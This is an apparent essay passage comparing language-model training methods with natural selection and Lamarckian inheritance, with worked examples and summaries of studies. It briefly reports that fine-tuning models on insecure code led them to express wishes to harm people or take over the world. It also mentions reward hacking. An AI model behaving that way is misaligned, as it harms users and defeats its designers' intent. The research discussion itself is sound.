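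Without a way to identify the same pattern over time, it is also hard to tell whether an update has strengthened an existing pattern (sorting) or turned it into a different one (transformation). The proponents accept that their model will predict poorly if each change depends heavily on the changes before it. In that case the system's motives would have a developmental history of the kind the blur experiments revealed in image networks.

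### Characters learned in pretraining

In *The Persona Selection Model*, three Anthropic researchers (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) propose variants that are easier to identify, the characters a model can imitate. Pretraining text comes from a great many people and describes many more, real and fictional, and on their account a model has to learn to imitate all of them to predict the text well. Post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, then picks out one character, the Assistant, and refines it.

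The proposal explains some odd experimental results. If researchers train a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, it may start to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, though the training examples mention neither. People who slip security holes into other people's programs are more likely than most to be malicious, so the examples are evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. The same training does not have this effect when the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code.

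In its strongest form, the proposal treats fine-tuning as updating the probabilities of different characters. Suppose a pretrained model's predictions give the Assistant a 90 percent chance of being competent and honest, a 9 percent chance of being careless and a 1 percent chance of being malicious, and that these characters would write insecure code 1, 20 and 80 percent of the time, respectively. After one example of insecure code, Bayes' rule changes the three chances to about 26, 51 and 23 percent. The malicious character is now more probable, though it is no worse than before.

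This is variational change, like the change in the beetles. Each character's share grows or shrinks according to how well it predicts the training examples, and the new shares are the starting point for the next example. If fine-tuning worked exactly like this, it would be selection within one model.

Studies of networks' internals give the idea some support. In versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned, researchers found an internal feature that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Marks and colleagues caution that current methods may find reused features like this one more easily than features that post-training creates from scratch.

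Marks and colleagues also think that the strongest form of the proposal goes too far. They cite an experiment in which small pretrained models seem to have learned to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. Post-training can also affect what a model writes outside the Assistant's lines. In one test, the model had to continue a user's message describing a coin flip that would decide between a harmless task and a very harmful one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the coin land on the side for the harmless task 88 percent of the time, and on the other side 1 percent of the time. Across variants of the test, the pretrained version did not strongly favor either side. A change in the Assistant's character alone would not obviously affect how the model continues a user's message.

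The word "refines" in the proposal also matters, because refining a character changes it in a way that selecting it would not. Marks and colleagues compare the reuse of characters to the vertebrate forelimb, which natural selection adapted into a wing in some lineages and a flipper in others. Sorting can produce such changes in a population, because new variants keep appearing, but reshaping a character in a single network is transformation.

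### Sampled answers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning produces variants that anyone can read and count. In the version used for mathematics and programming, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. The answers vary because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A program checks whether each answer is correct, so answers succeed or fail because of what they contain. The update then changes the weights to make the better answers more probable, and later answers resemble the ones that succeeded.

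Inheritance works here much as it does in birdsong. A successful answer exists first as text, then as a small change in the weights, and then as text again when the model writes something similar. On Godfrey-Smith's definition, the later answer counts as a replicate of the earlier one only to the extent that the earlier one explains their similarity. If the model already gave that answer 30 percent of the time, most of the similarity comes from pretraining.

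A small example shows how closely the update matches selection. Suppose a model gives only three answers to a problem. A is wrong and earns a reward of 0, while B and C are both correct and earn 1. Their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the average reward, r̄, is 0.4. Biologists describe selection among types that copy themselves exactly with the replicator rule, in which a type with share p and success r changes at the rate

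p(r − r̄)

Ordinary policy gradient, the basic method of reinforcement learning for language models, gives different rates for the same answers.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Replicator rule | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.094 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | +0.18 | +0.079 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | +0.06 | +0.014 |

Under the replicator rule, B and C, the two correct answers, grow at the same rate relative to their current frequency, because 0.18/0.3 and 0.06/0.1 are both 0.6. B therefore stays three times as common as C. Under the policy gradient, the relative growth rates are about 0.26 for B and 0.14 for C. B grows faster because it was already more common, even though both answers earn the same reward.

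The difference arises because a network does not store probabilities. It computes a score for each answer, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the average reward with respect to each score is p(r − r̄), which gives the same numbers as the replicator, but as changes in the scores. The change in an answer's probability is p times the difference between its score change and the weighted average of all the score changes, −0.084. For B this gives 0.3 × (0.18 + 0.084), or about 0.079. An answer's current probability therefore counts twice, once in the change to its score and once in the conversion to a probability.

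Both rules multiply by p, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but a very rare answer is nearly as unlikely to become more common. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 600 groups of 16 answers will contain a solution.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain what happens with the other groups. A common training method called GRPO gives each answer the score

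(r − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every answer fails, r and r̄ are both 0, so every score is 0 and the rewards provide no reason to change the weights.

Unlike reinforcement learning, pretraining pushes hardest towards what the model does not yet do. The text supplies the right token whether or not the model would have produced it, and gradient descent pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A right token with a probability of 0.001 gets a push of 0.999. Under the policy gradient used in reinforcement learning, a correct answer with the same probability gets an average push of about 0.001 if all the other answers are wrong. The comparison with selection therefore suits reinforcement learning much better than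 pretraining, because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the model already does.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only selects among answers the pretrained model could already give, it should make good answers more frequent without letting the model solve new problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

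The ranking of two models by pass@k can change with k. Suppose a pretrained model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 5 to 45 percent. But its pass@256 has fallen from about 100 percent to 50, because the pretrained model would almost certainly have solved both problems within 256 attempts.

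Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning, on several sets of mathematics problems. The reinforcement learning versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the pretrained models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight pretrained model solved about 9 percent more of the problems with 128 attempts. As reinforcement learning went on, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts also tended to fall, even while the success rate on a single attempt rose.

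With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. In a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. The pattern was similar in programming, where guesswork is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Further analysis suggested that the pretrained models were already fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models gave. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, did extend the range of problems it could solve. This fits the way the two kinds of update are calculated, because distillation supplies right answers that the model would not have produced.

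Other researchers have found exceptions. In ProRL, a project published in 2025, NVIDIA researchers continued reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The starting model had already gone through distillation, so distillation alone had not been enough for those tasks.

The three-answer example leaves out one way this could happen, because it treats each answer as a single unit. Real solutions have many steps, and different problems share steps. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in 10 billion attempts, which is effectively never. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 80 percent, the model will solve the hard problem about once in nine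 attempts, even though no one rewarded it for solving that problem. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) argues that language models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by combining old ones. Natural selection similarly builds complex organs by accumulating small changes, and no early ancestor had the finished organ, even as a rare variant.

Cai and colleagues tried to extend the range of five models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find out what a model could barely do or not do at all. They then trained it on a few of a teacher's solutions to problems near that limit, and then used reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The drop supports Yue and colleagues. The gain is weaker evidence against them than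 it may seem, because the teacher supplied variants that the model had not produced, which in biological terms is closer to immigration than to selection.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much reinforcement learning changes a model's answers. They tested a model with 4 billion weights on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American competition for school students. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then let the pretrained model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4 percent of positions, raised pass@1 to 18.4 percent, nine-tenths of the gain from reinforcement learning. Just forcing the pretrained model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised it to 13.2 percent.

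These results suggest that the pretrained model already had most of the skills it needed but failed to make a few decisions about when to use them. Those decisions had large effects: the substitutions nearly doubled the length of the answers. The gain also did not require the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues observed. With 256 attempts, the mixed method solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model alone.

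But Zhang and colleagues also found evidence against the simplest version of the sorting view, the idea that reinforcement learning just makes the pretrained model's already likely answers more likely. They tried a method that does this without training, and it helped a little on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME.

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues described the question as still open. All these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, and Yue and colleagues suggested that more training, or training in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns, might overcome the limits they found. Reinforcement learning can create abilities in other settings. For example, networks that started from random weights and learned Go only by playing themselves became better than any human. Even a game between two beginners has a winner, so training always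 has a success to build on, whereas a model that fails every attempt at a mathematics problem learns nothing from the result.

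## Do the equations shared by learning and evolution show that it is both?

Reinforcement learning sorts a model's answers much as selection sorts variants, while pretraining mostly reshapes the model. Some researchers think learning and evolution are more deeply connected, because the same equations describe both. If they are right, gradient descent might count as selection even when nothing inside the network competes.

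This argument centres on an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe evolving populations. It splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to sorting and a part due to change in the members, so we can use it to check which part gradient descent belongs to.

### The Price equation

Suppose a population contains several types of individual. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of the population and has a trait value θᵢ, such as neck length. Its fitness, wᵢ, is the factor by which its share grows over one generation, so its new share is wᵢqᵢ. The new shares still have to add up to 1, which means that the average fitness is 1. The trait value can change as well, by an amount Δθᵢ, for instance if offspring differ from their parents. The change in the average trait is the new average minus the old one:

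Δθ̄ = Σ qᵢwᵢ(θᵢ + Δθᵢ) − Σ qᵢθᵢ

Collecting the terms in θᵢ and the terms in Δθᵢ gives

Δθ̄ = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)θᵢ + Σ qᵢwᵢΔθᵢ

Because the average fitness is 1, the first sum is the covariance between fitness and the trait. The second is the average change within types, weighted by fitness. This is the Price equation:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

The first term, the covariance, is positive if types with high trait values tend to increase their share, and zero if all the members are alike. It accounts for all of the change in the beetles that birds ate. The second term covers every change between an individual and its later self or its offspring, whether from mutation, growth or learning. It accounts for all of the change if Lamarck's giraffes all stretch their necks by the same amount and leave the same number of young.

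If three equally common types have trait values of 1, 2 and 3 and fitnesses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the average trait value starts at 2. After one generation, the types' shares are one sixth, one third and one half, and the average is 2.33. No type's value has changed, so the whole increase comes from sorting.

Suppose a single learner has one weight, which starts at 2. Its performance rises by 0.5 for each unit of weight, and its step size is 2/3. One step up the slope adds 0.5 × 2/3 to the weight, which also brings it to 2.33. But a population of one has no variation, so its covariance is zero.

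| | Population | Single learner |
|---|---|---|
| Starting average | 2 | 2 |
| Change from sorting, Cov(w, θ) | +0.33 | 0 |
| Change in the members, E(wΔθ) | 0 | +0.33 |
| Final average | 2.33 | 2.33 |

Gradient descent and natural selection can move traits in the same way, but through different kinds of change. The Price equation separates change caused by selection among individuals from change that happens within individuals or between parent and offspring. By that division, gradient descent on one model is the second kind, because there are no other models to select among. It resembles Lamarck's account of giraffes, in which each animal lengthened its neck by stretching and passed the added length to its offspring.

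### Frank's law

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, nevertheless uses the equation to bring learning and selection together. His law is

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force, f, is the slope of performance with respect to the traits or weights. The metric, M, determines how far a given slope moves them in each direction. The bias, b, covers changes from other sources, and ξ is noise that averages to zero.

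The first term can be derived by fitting a straight line to a plot of each type's fitness against its trait value. The line's slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the trait, so the covariance equals the variance times the slope. In the example with three types, the variance is 2/3 and the slope is 0.5, which gives the same 0.33 as before. With many traits, the variance becomes a matrix that records how much each trait varies and which traits vary together. The second term of the Price equation becomes the bias.

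Frank then shows that many learning algorithms have the same form, including stochastic gradient descent (the usual small-batch version of gradient descent) and Adam (a popular refinement of it).

| | Metric, M | Force, f | Bias, b | Noise, ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variances and covariances of the traits | Slope of fitness against the traits | Changes between parents and offspring | Chance events |
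| Stochastic gradient descent | One step size for every weight | Gradient of performance | None | Random choice of data |
| Adam | A separate step size for each weight, smaller where recent gradients were large or noisy | Gradient of performance | Momentum from earlier gradients | Random choice of data |

The single learner's change was in the second term of the Price equation, but it is in the first term of Frank's law, next to natural selection. Frank makes this switch in two stages.

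He first imagines a population whose members cluster ever more closely around their average. The slope of the fitted line then approaches the gradient at a single point, which is what a learning algorithm uses. He also points out that anyone who knows M, f, b and ξ can calculate the movement without knowing what share of the population each type makes up. The mathematics is therefore the same whether M is the covariance matrix of a population or the metric of a single learner, which is a rule for turning slopes into distances.

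The crowding also reduces the movement, though. If the three types have values of 1.9, 2 and 2.1 and the slope is still 0.5, the variance and the movement both fall to a hundredth of what they were. If all the members are the same, selection produces no movement. The single learner keeps moving because its 2/3 is a step size that an engineer chose, rather than a variance.

Frank acknowledges that the two cases differ in whether the metric and the slopes come from a population's frequencies or from something else, and he calls the law "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts".

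### What the law can establish about causes

Splitting the equation into terms can still be useful, even if the split is only notation. Because M has the same role in both settings, the law explains why evolution and engineering face different limits. A population cannot respond to selection along a direction in which its members do not vary, however much a change in that direction would improve fitness. Strong selection also uses up variation, which slows further change until mutation restores it. Engineers, by contrast, can choose M to suit the problem.

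But the law cannot identify the cause of a change, because a type's fitness in the Price equation is just the factor by which its share grew. Suppose birds eat most of the green beetles in one field because green is easy to see, and a flood happens to drown the same number of green beetles in another. The covariance between colour and fitness is the same in both fields, but the first change is due to selection and the second to drift.

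In a later paper, Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, traces the Price equation to an elementary rule about products. If z = bx, then

Δz = bΔx + x′Δb

where x′ is the new value of x. Economists use the same rule to study pay gaps. Suppose one group has 10 years of schooling and earns £2,000 for each year of it, and another has 12 years and earns £2,500 for each. The gap of £10,000 splits into £4,000 for the extra schooling, at the first group's rate, and £6,000 for the higher rate. With the second group's rate as the reference, the split is £5,000 and £5,000. The algebra is correct both times, and a causal reading depends on which comparison the economist has in mind. Nobody concludes that pay gaps are a form of natural selection because the same rule describes them.

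Biologists have had similar disagreements about selection itself. R. A. Fisher defined the direct effect of natural selection on average fitness as the change caused by shifts in gene frequencies, with the average effect of each gene held fixed. Others objected that those effects usually change along with the frequencies. Frank thinks neither side will persuade the other, because they disagree about what to hold fixed rather than about the mathematics.

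He does see a causal similarity between selection and gradient descent. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates a network's gradient, traces an error back to the weights that contributed to it. Natural selection, in his account, implicitly traces reproductive success back to genes. Both work one factor at a time, and interactions between factors hinder them.

The two processes do achieve similar results, but they depend on different events. Backpropagation calculates how the loss would change if a weight were slightly different, without needing a network that has the different weight. Natural selection needs individuals that carry the different gene and leave more or fewer offspring. If the types with values of 1 and 3 were removed from the example, the remaining population would stay at 2 until mutation supplied new variants, while the single learner at 2 would still move to 2.33.

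The answer can also depend on what counts as a member of the population. Frank applies the Price equation repeatedly, to groups and then to the individuals within them, so change in a group can turn out to be sorting among its members. In reinforcement learning, if the members are whole models, there is only one, and all the change is in the second term. If the members are the answers a model might give, each answer keeps its content while its probability changes, so the rise in average reward comes entirely from the covariance term.

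That does not make every training method selective at some level. Pretraining also changes the probabilities of tokens, and we can define a token's "fitness" as its new probability divided by its old one. The covariance will then match the change, whether or not the model ever produced the token. The description is informative for reinforcement learning only because the update depends on the success of answers the model gave, which is a fact outside the equation.

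### Deriving a gradient from selection

Frank's law puts learning and selection in a common notation. Other researchers have tried to prove the stronger claim that mutation and selection follow a gradient.

An early result concerned a single network. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a procedure that adds a small random number to every weight and compares the losses before and after. It always accepts a mutation that lowers the loss. If a mutation raises the loss by ΔU, it accepts it with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β makes the test stricter. They proved that for very small mutations with variance σ², the average path over many runs is gradient descent with a learning rate of

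βσ²/2

In the toy network from earlier, a σ of 0.01 and a β of 2 give a learning rate of 0.0001. About a thousand proposed mutations would move the weight as far, on average, as one ordinary update at a rate of 0.1. Simulations confirmed that the correspondence can hold for mutations of realistic size, in both shallow and deep networks.

Whitelam and colleagues stress that the procedure doesn't need a population. It is still selective in a minimal sense, because it has to compare two variants, the old weights and the mutated ones. Gradient descent follows the same average path without that comparison.

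A later online forum post claimed that natural selection, under certain conditions, is mathematically equivalent to stochastic gradient descent. In its simplest model, a parent produces one perfect copy and one mutant, and the fitter of the two is more likely to found the next generation. The proof assumes a fixed measure of fitness, a genome made of continuous numbers, tiny mutations that are equally likely in every direction, and no exchange of genes. It concludes that the average step is in the direction of the fitness gradient. The author extended the argument to larger populations whose members exchange genes, assuming that each mutation eventually spreads to everyone or disappears.

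A critic replied that this was not an equivalence, partly because the noise differs. If every training example pushes two weights in the same direction, both up or both down, and these pushes cancel out over the whole dataset, a random batch will still move the two weights together. In the model of selection, random mutations move them independently. The critic also objected that in this model the relationship between step size and the steepness of the slope varies with the rule for survival, whereas gradient descent has a fixed learning rate. And in biology, selection usually means that some individuals leave more descendants than others, but this model always has exactly one successor.

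The author accepted that the proof did not cover the distribution of the noise, and said that the claim was about a broad class of methods that includes Adam. The critic replied that if mutations are tiny and favour no direction, only the gradient can give the average step a direction, so nearly any method that improves performance by small local changes would pass the same test. This seems right. Such proofs establish that selection moves towards better performance, which is why it was a candidate explanation for adaptation in the first place, but they don't establish that every process that does this is selection.

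The philosopher Daniel Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, gives a derivation that keeps the population. The organisms reproduce asexually, and each genotype is a list of continuous numbers. In every generation, individuals multiply in proportion to their fitness, F, and each child's genotype then receives a random mutation from a bell-shaped distribution with variance μ². Grimmer divides the population into narrow bell-shaped groups and follows one of them, a lineage with average genotype φ and variance σ². If the group is narrow compared with the curves in the fitness landscape, its average changes according to

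φ′ = φ + σ²∇log F(φ) + ξ

This is noisy gradient ascent on the logarithm of fitness, with the variance of the group as the learning rate. For example, if a group has an average of 2 and a variance of 2/3, and log fitness rises by 0.5 per unit, the average moves to 2.33, as it did for the three types in the Price example. The fitness landscape may change between generations, much as each batch of training data gives a slightly different loss.

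The noise comes from the way the simulation tracks the population, not from anything that happens to the organisms. Mutation adds μ² to the variance in every generation, and the group would eventually become too wide for the approximation to work. To prevent this, Grimmer repeatedly picks a narrower group at random from within the current one and follows that instead. The noise term ξ is the difference between the two groups' averages. Running many lineages and weighting them by fitness recovers the full population.

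Here φ is the average of many individuals who differ, and if σ² is zero, the slope has no effect. The derivation therefore supports using gradient methods to simulate evolution, which is Grimmer's purpose. It gives no reason to call an ordinary training run evolution. Grimmer classes the updates within a run as ontogenic and only the changes between runs as evolutionary.

### Training with a real population

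Evolution strategies, which train a network by testing many altered copies of it, come closer to biology because their variants actually exist. Until recently, researchers used them mainly on networks with at most a few million weights, often with populations of 10,000 or more. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to train all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion weights, with a population of only 30.

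In each round, the program makes the copies by adding random noise to every weight. Copy i has weights θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of random numbers and σ sets their scale. Each copy attempts the training problems and receives a reward. The program converts the rewards into scores, Zᵢ, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then updates the original model:

θ′ = θ + α × (1/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

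Here N is the number of copies and α is the learning rate. The model's weights move towards the noise in the copies that did well and away from the noise in those that did badly. The method never calculates a gradient, but the average over many copies approximates one. Each copy always gives its most probable answer, so differences in reward come from differences in the weights. In GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, a single model produces varied answers instead.

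The experiments with language models set α to half of σ. If copy i has a fitness of 1 + Zᵢ/2, the update then equals the covariance term of the Price equation. In the toy example described earlier, the copy with a weight of 0.1 had a lower loss than the copy with a weight of −0.1. Their scores are therefore 1 and −1, their fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5, and the average weight moves from 0 to 0.05. Unlike an ordinary gradient step, this update is sorting in the Price equation's sense.

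The resemblance to biology is still incomplete. The program discards both copies and starts the next round with fresh copies of a model at 0.05, so no variation passes from one generation to the next. A copy that scored more than two standard deviations below the average would also have negative fitness, which no animal can have.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a task in which a model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The table below shows the percentage of problems solved. The GRPO results are for groups of 30 answers.

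| Model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion weights | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion weights | 31.2 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion weights | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies did best on all seven models in the study, even though they used the same settings for every model and the researchers tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each one. This is surprising because randomly changing billions of weights seems a hopeless way to search. Researchers can also now compare the models produced by two working methods, one that uses a population of models and one that doesn't.

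### Do the two routes produce different models?

Whether training involved selection among models would matter little for most purposes if it made no difference to the finished model. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) tested this by training the same 4-billion-weight model with evolution strategies and with GRPO on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. With 300 rounds on a single task, evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four tasks, though by much less than in the earlier study. With 100 rounds, they beat it on three.

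The researchers then trained the models on the four tasks in sequence, for 100 rounds each, and measured how far the weights had moved. They also gave the models two tests that were not part of the training, MMLU for general knowledge and IFEval for following instructions.

| | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the weight change after all four tasks | 173 | 1.84 |
| Share of weights almost unchanged | 2.1% | 87.7% |
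| MMLU (77.5% before training) | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| IFEval (79.7% before training) | 81.9% | 78.4% |

The two methods reached similar accuracy by changing the weights in very different ways. Evolution strategies moved the weights about 94 times as far and altered nearly all of them, and the two changes were almost at right angles. Yet both models were in the same region of the loss surface. When Hoy and colleagues blended the two sets of weights in different proportions, the blends performed about as well as the originals, and sometimes better.

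Most of the extra distance turned out to be a random walk. The majority of directions in the space of weights have little effect on the task, so the scores contain almost no information about them, and the update in those directions is close to pure noise. The theory predicts that the squared length of this random movement is

α²dT/N

where d is the number of weights and T is the number of rounds. With 4 billion weights, 30 copies and the learning rate of 0.00075 that the researchers used, the predicted length is about 87 after the first 100 rounds and 173 after 400. The measured lengths were 87.28 and 173.00.

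This resembles what biologists call drift, in which changes that make no difference to success accumulate at random, and do so faster in small populations. The finished weights therefore contain changes that the reward does not explain, though these are smaller in larger populations. By the same formula, it would take about 225,000 copies per round instead of 30 to reduce the random movement after the first task to 1.00, the length of GRPO's whole change. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a network with about three million weights, in which evolution strategies with a large enough population performed nearly as well as stochastic gradient descent.

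The two methods would still differ with more copies, because evolution strategies improve the average reward of many altered models, whereas gradient descent improves the reward of one. If a narrow range of weights gives excellent results but slightly different weights do badly, gradient descent can settle there, while evolution strategies will tend to move elsewhere if their altered models spread beyond that range. Qiu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which networks trained by evolution strategies were more robust to changes in their weights than networks trained with a gradient estimate for a single solution. They suggest that this also makes evolution strategies less prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by behaviour its designers did not want.

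The effects on behaviour are less clear than the effects on weights. In the comparison by Hoy and colleagues, evolution strategies lost general knowledge but gained on following instructions, and GRPO did the reverse. Evolution strategies also changed the model's answers more on tasks it wasn't being trained on, relative to the change on the trained task. This ratio averaged 0.53, compared with 0.23 for GRPO, but it varied widely across only three seeds. With 300 rounds per task instead of 100, evolution strategies clearly damaged performance on earlier tasks.

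*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reached a more negative conclusion. It argued that Qiu and colleagues had not looked closely enough at how models deteriorate as training continues. Hoy and colleagues note that it used smaller models, with 1 and 1.5 billion weights, and that it attributed the forgetting to larger and more widespread changes in the weights.

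Evidence from outside language models points the other way. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) describes a comparison in which Nisioti and colleagues changed the networks' tasks and environments. Evolution strategies balanced adapting and remembering best, ahead of several reinforcement learning methods. Genetic algorithms, which also mutate and select, adapted most readily but forgot more. Population-based methods therefore do not all affect memory in the same way.

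Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred pictures, each generated by a small network, by choosing their favourites from sets of mutated variants. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared these networks with others trained by gradient descent to produce the same pictures. The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned each network on part of its picture, first towards an altered version and then back to the original, and measured the damage to the rest. The gradient-trained networks forgot significantly more, although better design and tuning narrowed the gap.

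Two networks with the same output can therefore differ in ways that appear only when training continues. But the comparison may favour the Picbreeder networks, because the researchers made most of the altered pictures by varying a single weight in one of them, which left that network one small change away from the new target. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of selection from the effect of having no target, because Picbreeder's visitors selected whatever looked interesting, whereas gradient descent had a finished picture to match from the start.

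## Does fine-tuning continue one life or start a new generation?

The Picbreeder comparison depended on training finished networks again, and most language models go through something similar. Engineers pretrain a model once, then copy its weights and fine-tune the copies for different purposes. Each copy starts with everything the pretrained model learned. A fine-tuned copy could count as the same individual as the pretrained model at a later age, or as its offspring.

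In animals, it is easy to tell a new generation from the continuation of one life. A foal starts as a single cell and inherits almost nothing of what its parents learned or how their bodies changed, because animals' reproductive cells are separate from the rest of the body.

### The barrier between body and germ line

In the 1880s the German biologist August Weismann divided an animal's cells into two kinds. The germ line consists of the eggs, the sperm and the cells that give rise to them. All the other cells make up the body and die with the animal. Each germ line produces a new body and a new germ line, but the body contributes nothing to later germ lines. In a mouse embryo, the future eggs or sperm separate from the other cells about a week after fertilisation.

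Weismann cut off the tails of mice for five generations, and none of their 901 young had a shorter tail. This was a weak test of Lamarck's theory, because the theory was about changes that animals cause by their own activity, such as stretching, and not about injuries.

The barrier is only one reason a horse cannot pass on the muscles it gains by ploughing. Even if some signal from the muscles reached its eggs or sperm, the horse would need a way to turn stronger muscles into the DNA changes that would build stronger muscles in a foal. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) gives reasons to think this would be very hard. The genome does not have a separate part for each part of the body, as a blueprint does. It does not hold enough information to specify the number, position and type of every cell, and most traits depend on many genes, each of which affects many traits.

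Weismann's separation has exceptions. Plants grow flowers from the same tips that produce stems and leaves, so a mutation in a growing branch can end up in its seeds. Roundworms pass on small RNA molecules that affect which genes are active, sometimes for several generations. Bacteria are single cells, so they have no division between body cells and reproductive cells. Some cut pieces of DNA from an invading virus and insert them into their own DNA, and their descendants inherit resistance to that virus.

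Selection can explain other apparent exceptions. In the 1950s the biologist Conrad Waddington exposed fruit flies to a heat shock and bred from those whose wings then lacked certain cross-veins. Ng and Kinjo (2022), in *Computational Modelling of Plasticity-Led Evolution*, recount that after about 20 generations the flies developed these wings without any heat shock. Ng and Kinjo stress that such a shift requires genetic change through mutation or recombination. The heat did not cause that genetic change. The acquired trait became hereditary because Waddington had selected among flies that differed genetically in how they responded to heat.

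### Weights as both body and germ line

A language model has no barrier like the one between an animal's body and its germ line. Its weights produce its behaviour, as a body does, and people copy those same weights to make new models. A copy therefore inherits everything that training changed, including mistakes and unintended habits. Gilestro (2026) applies population genetics to models in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* and observes that a weight file makes it trivial to pass on acquired traits, as Lamarck thought organisms did.

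Mitchell and Cheney compare evolution to training a network that learns to compress images, and development to the part of the network that expands them again. They see an important difference in that each new machine-learning model starts from random weights and learns from data, whereas each animal inherits what evolution has already encoded.

This is true of pretraining, but the contrast breaks down for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model inherits the results of pretraining, much as a foal inherits the results of horse evolution. But the foal has to build its body from a compressed description, its genome, while the fine-tuned model starts with the finished weights, so what the pretrained model learned isn't lost in the transfer.

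Language models can also reproduce more as animals do. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, compared several methods. In one, a parent passes on only a string of text, its "genome", and each child is a new model trained on that string. Errors in producing the string supply variation, and every generation needs a full training run. In another, the parent passes on its weight file. Copying the file takes little compute and introduces no errors, but a lineage of identical copies cannot evolve. Fine-tuning the copies supplies the missing variation. Hintze lists copying followed by fine-tuning as another method but did not test it.

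| | What the offspring receives | What it still has to build | What becomes of the parent's learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | DNA in a fertilised egg | Its whole body | Lost, unless the parent teaches it |
| Model trained from a "genome" | A string of text | All its weights | Lost, unless the string contains it |
| Fine-tuned copy | All the weights | Nothing | Kept, until further training overwrites it |

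Lamarckian inheritance can make adaptation much faster. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study a population in which each individual chooses between two actions. Everyone in a generation faces the same conditions, and only those who chose the right action reproduce. One action is right with probability p, and a lineage inherits a probability f of choosing it. The best value of f is p, since a lineage that always makes the same choice will eventually die out. Any other value reduces the lineage's expected logarithmic growth in each generation by

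p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

If p is 0.8 and f is 0.5, the loss is about 0.19. When inherited behaviour is fixed, the population can adapt only if a lineage that already has the right value outgrows the others. If that lineage starts as one individual in a million, it needs roughly 72 generations to reach half the population. When individuals can learn and pass on what they learn, the time needed to adapt does not depend on how rare the best behaviour was at the start.

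The same inheritance preserves errors. In an extension of the model, individuals also search among variants of themselves, using the same mistaken standard that guides their learning. They converge on the wrong behaviour, and do so faster when they search more widely.

### One base model and its descendants

Suppose a company pretrains a base model, fine-tunes it into a chatbot and deletes the earlier weights. It makes sense to call the chatbot the same individual as the base model, because there is only one sequence of weights.

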